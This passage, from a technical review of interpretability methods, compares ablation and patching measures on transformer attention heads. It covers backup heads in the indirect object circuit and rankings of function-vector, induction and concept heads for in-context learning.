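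A freezing test gives more direct evidence of repair. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the eight backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, so they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Without freezing, the backup heads' direct contribution had risen by 1.11, so other parts of the model probably made up for some of the loss. Freezing the eight heads ranked highest by Gong and colleagues' own method lowered the logit difference by 0.90, against 0.27 for random heads, with a wide margin of error of 0.37.

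The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The score agreed in direction with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Interactions between groups of heads

Removing a second group can also show which heads depend on one another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the cross-interaction between each S-inhibition head and each duplicate-token, induction and previous-token head. All 36 values were negative, between −0.004 and −0.503, so each head had less effect once the other in the pair was corrupted. This is expected if the earlier heads supply information that the S-inhibition heads pass on.

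All eight cross-interactions between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers were positive. Corrupting S-inhibition head 8.6 halved the harm from both negative name movers, changing their TIEs from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41. As with the induction heads, the second head has less effect when the first is corrupted, but the sign differs because induction heads help the answer and negative name movers harm it. A cross-interaction is therefore hard to interpret without the two single effects.

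### Activations the model never produces

Ablation can put the model into a state that no prompt produces, which may cause some of the damage and some of the repair. Zero ablation carries the greatest risk of this. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor in the final normalisation shrank on 91% of those tokens after resampling, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting it. Only the normalisation comes after those heads in this model, so no later component could have caused the rise.

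Mean ablation carries a similar risk, as the earlier example of two neurons on a circle shows, and even a value from a real prompt may be inconsistent with the other activations in the run. Some of what Li and Janson call spoofing is intended in a corrupting patch, because the experimenter wants the model to respond as if this component had processed x', but the inconsistency with the other activations is an unwanted side effect.

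Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the normalisation fixed, patching single paths, or avoiding zero ablation. In their search for backups, Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation divisors at their clean values. The known backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, and the ranking improved from 94% to 98%. Normalisation therefore explains little of the backup effect in this circuit.

Guo and colleagues treat a score above 1 as a warning, because the ideal version of their measure can't exceed 1. No component scored above 1 on factual recall. But the check uses only the output, so it wouldn't detect an unnatural activation that changed the output by a normal amount.

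### Finding the cause of a disagreement

| Pattern | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| PIE and TIE near 0, large loss from zero ablation | The component has the same value on both prompts | Compare its two activations, then try a corrupted prompt that changes it |
| Large TIE, little loss from zero ablation | The component is nearly silent on the clean prompt, and the patch inserts a harmful signal | Measure its clean contribution and compare it with the contrast between prompts |
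| Large loss from zero ablation, little from mean or optimal ablation | The component supplies a constant, or zero is an unnatural value | Repeat zero ablation with normalisation fixed, and take the mean over a wider range of text |
| Large direct-to-output effect, little loss from ablation | Later components or normalisation compensate | Hold later components at their clean values, then release one group at a time |
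| Little loss from ablation until another group is gone | The component is a backup | Remove the other group and freeze the suspected backup at its intact value |
| Ablating a component with a positive direct effect improves the answer | A later component stops cancelling it, or normalisation enlarges the remaining contributions | Fix the normalisation and see whether the improvement remains |
| Restoring and ablating select different components | The effect depends on the rest of the run, or the replacement values differ | Run the corrupting patch as well, using the same prompt pairs |

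## Heads for in-context learning, ranked in several ways

Most of the comparisons so far used the indirect object task, where earlier work had already identified a circuit. In-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt, has no such circuit to use as a reference. For example, given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model should answer "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Researchers have ranked attention heads for this ability by indirect effect, by attention pattern and by how similar their outputs stay across prompts, and the top heads mostly differ between these rankings.

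### Selecting function-vector heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. They scored each head at the last token of the prompt:

1. Take 100 prompts for one task, each with ten correct examples and a new query, and average the head's output over them.
2. Make further prompts in the same form, but shuffle the example answers so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
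3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt with the head's output set to the average from step 1, and record how much the right answer's probability rises.
4. Average the rise over 25 shuffled prompts per task, then over tasks (18 for GPT-J).

The result is an AIE. Each term in it is a PIE, except that the restored value is a mean over many clean prompts instead of the activation from a single matched prompt. Those clean prompts have different queries, so whatever the head carries about one query mostly averages out. This removes most of the measured effect of a head that supplies the word "dirty", but can preserve the full effect of a head that carries "give the opposite".

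Shuffled answers are still words of the right kind, such as capital cities, so a head that signals only the kind of answer scores close to zero.

The highest AIE was only about 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, so restoring the best head raised the right answer's probability by 4 to 5 percentage points. Todd and colleagues kept the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and the top 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B, about 2% in each case. Later papers call these function-vector heads.

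### What the summed vector does

A task's function vector is the sum of the selected heads' mean outputs for that task. Todd and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks.

| Model | Shuffled examples, without and with the vector | No examples, without and with the vector |
|---|---|---|
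| GPT-J | 39.1%, 90.8% | 5.5%, 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5%, 90.7% | 6.7%, 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3%, 96.5% | 8.2%, 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples, though removing this filter changed little in GPT-J. Selecting heads by AIE helped. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of the whole residual stream, GPT-J reached only 9.5% with no examples.

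The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

Todd and colleagues argue that the vector triggers a computation in later layers and does not contain the answer. Adding it near the end of the model had almost no effect. A fixed shift between word vectors also cannot produce antonyms. If adding v to "big" gave "small", adding v to "small" would have to give "big", which is possible only if v is zero.

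These results don't measure the joint indirect effect of the ten heads. One of GPT-J's top ten is in layer 24, but the vector goes in at layer 9, so the layers in between receive a signal that they never get from this head in a normal run. The vector's success shows that the heads' outputs encode the task in a form the model can use, but ablation is needed to test whether the model depends on these heads.

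### Induction heads

The older explanation of in-context learning relies on induction heads, which researchers identify by attention alone, without patching or an outcome measure. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens. For every repeated token, they measured how strongly a head attended to the token that had followed the first occurrence. The induction score is the average over 1,000 such sequences.

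Induction heads and function-vector heads can have similar attention patterns in prompts with examples. The same marker comes before every example answer and at the end of the prompt. An induction head attends to whatever followed earlier copies of the current token, so at the final marker it attends to the example answers. GPT-J's ten function-vector heads mostly attend there too, but Todd and colleagues found that only three of them had high induction scores on random tokens.

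Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by each score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two lists shared no heads in seven models and 5–15% of their heads in the other five. In a model with 1,024 heads, a 5–15% overlap is one to three heads out of about 20, and in the smallest model each list contains a single head. Two random lists would share 2% on average, so an overlap of 5–15% is more than chance. The scores are related even where the lists don't overlap. In most models, heads on one list were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of the other score.

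### Removing each set of heads

To test which set the models depend on, Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the heads in order of each score, by replacing their outputs with averages over the task prompts. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples in each prompt. They computed the function-vector scores for this test on 26 other tasks.

Removing function-vector heads did the most damage, but removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random heads. Because the two scores are related, Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test, leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa.

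| Outcome | Induction heads removed | Function-vector heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after ten examples | About the same as removing random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters | A large fall, with a gap between the two sets that widens with model size |
| Token-loss difference | The larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, with a gap that narrows with size | The smaller effect |

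In the 70-million-parameter model, the two sets had similar effects on accuracy. Zero ablation and replacement with another head's output supported the same conclusions.

The token-loss difference explains much of the conflict with older work. It is the model's average error on the 50th token of a text minus its error on the 500th, so it is large when a long context helps prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which made the original case for induction heads, used this measure and found that ablating most other heads appeared to improve the score. The paper attributes this to tokens that are predictable both with and without the context. If an ablation makes the model worse at predicting these tokens without the context, the context accounts for more of the correct predictions, and the score rises even though the model has got worse.

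The accuracy test is also biased toward function-vector heads. The function-vector score selects heads by their effect on the right answer in prompts with examples, and the ablation then measures accuracy on the same kind of prompt, whereas the induction score doesn't use answers. Testing on new tasks shows that the selection isn't specific to the old ones, but ablating function-vector heads would still be expected to lower accuracy more than ablating induction heads.

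The exclusion test can't show whether a head near the top of both lists matters because it copies tokens or because it carries information about the task, since that head stays intact when the other heads on either list are removed. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the effect of such heads to the function-vector mechanism. They also found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, while no induction head developed a high function-vector score. They suspect that induction helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism.

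The ablations answer one objection to the AIE ranking, which is that a score based on restoring patches could miss induction heads. In the indirect object task, these heads had almost no PIE but a large TIE. If this fully explained their low AIE, removing them from intact runs should have lowered accuracy, but in the larger models it did so no more than removing random heads.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the tests with exclusion on three models: a baseline, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs some layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for accuracy after examples. In the last two, induction heads mattered more for predicting tokens late in a text.

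*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) confirms that function-vector heads matter for tasks whose answers are not in the prompt. But in its ordinarily trained model, removing just two previous-token heads, which neither ranking is designed to find, brought accuracy close to zero.

### Heads that represent a concept alike in every format

A third method ranks heads by what their outputs have in common. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested seven concepts, such as antonym and singular–plural, in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. Each concept appeared in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple choice. Each combination of concept and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050.

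One ranking scores heads by how strongly their outputs group by concept, regardless of prompt format. A head's score is the correlation, across pairs of prompts, between the similarity of its outputs and a variable that is 1 if the two prompts share a concept and 0 if they don't. Summing the outputs of the top heads gives a concept vector.

The table compares this list with an AIE ranking averaged over all three formats.

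| Model | Shared in the top 5 | Shared in the top 20 | Shared in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the two sets are largely distinct. This is true of the top heads, but the longer lists overlap more. Two random lists of 100 heads would share about 10 in Llama 3.1 8B and 2 in the 70B model. The actual lists share about three times as many in both models.

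To test the vectors outside the format they came from, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts with two competing tasks. Each prompt gave three antonym examples, then two English–French translations, then a query. Without intervention, the models tended to translate the query. The table shows which token's probability rose most when the researchers added an antonym vector to Llama 3.1 70B for the query "salty".

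| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French examples | "su", the start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

This is one prompt, but the general pattern was similar. Function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors were more consistent when they didn't. Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they seem able to strengthen a task already in the prompt but not to introduce one.

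All of this is consistent with Todd and colleagues' finding that function vectors work across templates, because their 20 alternative templates changed labels and punctuation but kept the prompts open-ended.

The set of function-vector heads changes less between prompt formats than the vectors themselves do. When Opiełka and colleagues took activations from one format and restored them in another, the five highest-scoring heads always included at least one of the usual top five function-vector heads and none of the top five concept heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, three heads were in the top ten for every format. But even these heads' outputs for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

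Opiełka and colleagues infer that function-vector heads are the main cause of the behaviour in every format. The evidence for multiple choice is weak, because patching activations from another format into multiple-choice prompts gave a maximum AIE of only 0.01 to 0.02. Patching from multiple choice into open-ended English gave a maximum of 0.23, which is surprising given that the multiple-choice vector mainly produced a bracket in the steering experiment. The strength of the intervention may explain part of the difference, since the patch gave one head its normal output, while steering added the outputs of five heads at ten times their strength.

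### Removing ranked heads in 17 models

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested several rankings of attention heads by ablating heads. Their models, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters, saw three solved examples and then had to complete a pattern such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. People had done a version of the same task while researchers recorded their brain activity with EEG. The recordings were used to rank heads in another way, by how closely the similarities among a head's outputs for different patterns matched the similarities among the brain signals for those patterns.

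Pinier and colleagues set the outputs of heads to zero at every token, starting from the top of each ranking and removing more heads at each step. They compared the resulting accuracy with the average accuracy across five random removals of the same number of heads. The table gives the largest accuracy loss beyond that from random removal, averaged over the models.

| Ranking | Largest extra loss | Share of heads removed at that point |
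|---|---|---|
| Estimated AIE | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Similar outputs for the same pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Attention to the odd one out | At most 0.3 points | No clear peak |

The table probably understates the AIE ranking's lead. The models' accuracy averaged about 63% before ablation, so after a loss of 42.6 points beyond random removal, it could not fall much further. The AIE scores also came from open-ended prompts, while the ablation used multiple choice, so here too the selected heads transferred between formats.

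A head's attention pattern may reveal little about its importance. The attention of heads that attend to the odd one out resembled where people looked, yet removing 800 of these heads from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%. Removing the top 800 heads by patching score lowered it to zero. Removing random heads did more harm than removing odd-one-out heads, although the random sets didn't match the ranked sets' distribution over layers.

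The result for concept heads is harder to reconcile with the previous study, in which patching found no strong effect for any of them. One explanation is that the task needs several of these heads at once, which restoring patches would not detect. Another is that the lists overlap more as they get longer, so removing 19.5% of the heads in order of the concept ranking may remove many with a high AIE. Repeating the ablation with exclusion, as Yin and Steinhardt did, would help decide between these explanations. The two studies also used different tasks.

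### Gradient estimates in Llama-3.1-70B

For the other models, Pinier and colleagues estimated the AIE from gradients. They checked the estimates against exact patching only in Llama-3.1-70B. The estimated and exact effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 but a rank correlation of only 0.60. The two methods still shared 19 of their top 20 heads, 45 of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150.

These figures are consistent if most heads have almost no effect, as Opiełka and colleagues found in the same model on their own tasks. A few large effects would then dominate the Pearson correlation, while the rank correlation would mostly reflect the order of heads with effects near zero, as in the earlier comparison of PIE and TIE rankings.

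The estimates are therefore good enough to select function-vector heads in this model, but not to order the rest. The check covers only the top 150 heads, while 12.5% of the heads in a model this size is 640. Good agreement in one model also doesn't guarantee good agreement in the other 16, as the comparison of the two robot-control models showed earlier.

### Which disagreements better measurement could settle

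Some of these rankings differ because they use different methods to measure the same kind of effect, and further experiments could resolve those differences. Exact patching would show where the gradient estimates differ from the true AIE. Removing concept heads one at a time and in groups would show whether they have effects that restoring patches did not detect.

Whether to use a signed score is another such choice. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected heads in three Pythia models by how sensitive they were to the example answers, and some of the selected heads made the right answer less likely. Todd and colleagues' signed AIE would rank a head with that effect near the bottom.

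Other rankings differ because they measure different things, so more accurate scores would not make them agree. An induction score describes where a head attends. A concept score describes what a head's outputs have in common but, like a probe, doesn't show whether later layers use that shared information. Accuracy after ten examples and the token-loss difference measure different abilities, though researchers have called both "in-context learning".

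Representing a task is also different from performing it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) added function vectors to Gemma 2-2B on prompts without examples. On one pattern rule, ABA, this raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. With nine retrieval heads set to zero, accuracy with the same vector was only 13%, because the model could no longer turn the task into an answer. Todd and colleagues' score is likely to miss such heads, because a retrieval head's contribution depends on the particular query, and averaging the head's output over many queries removes most of it.
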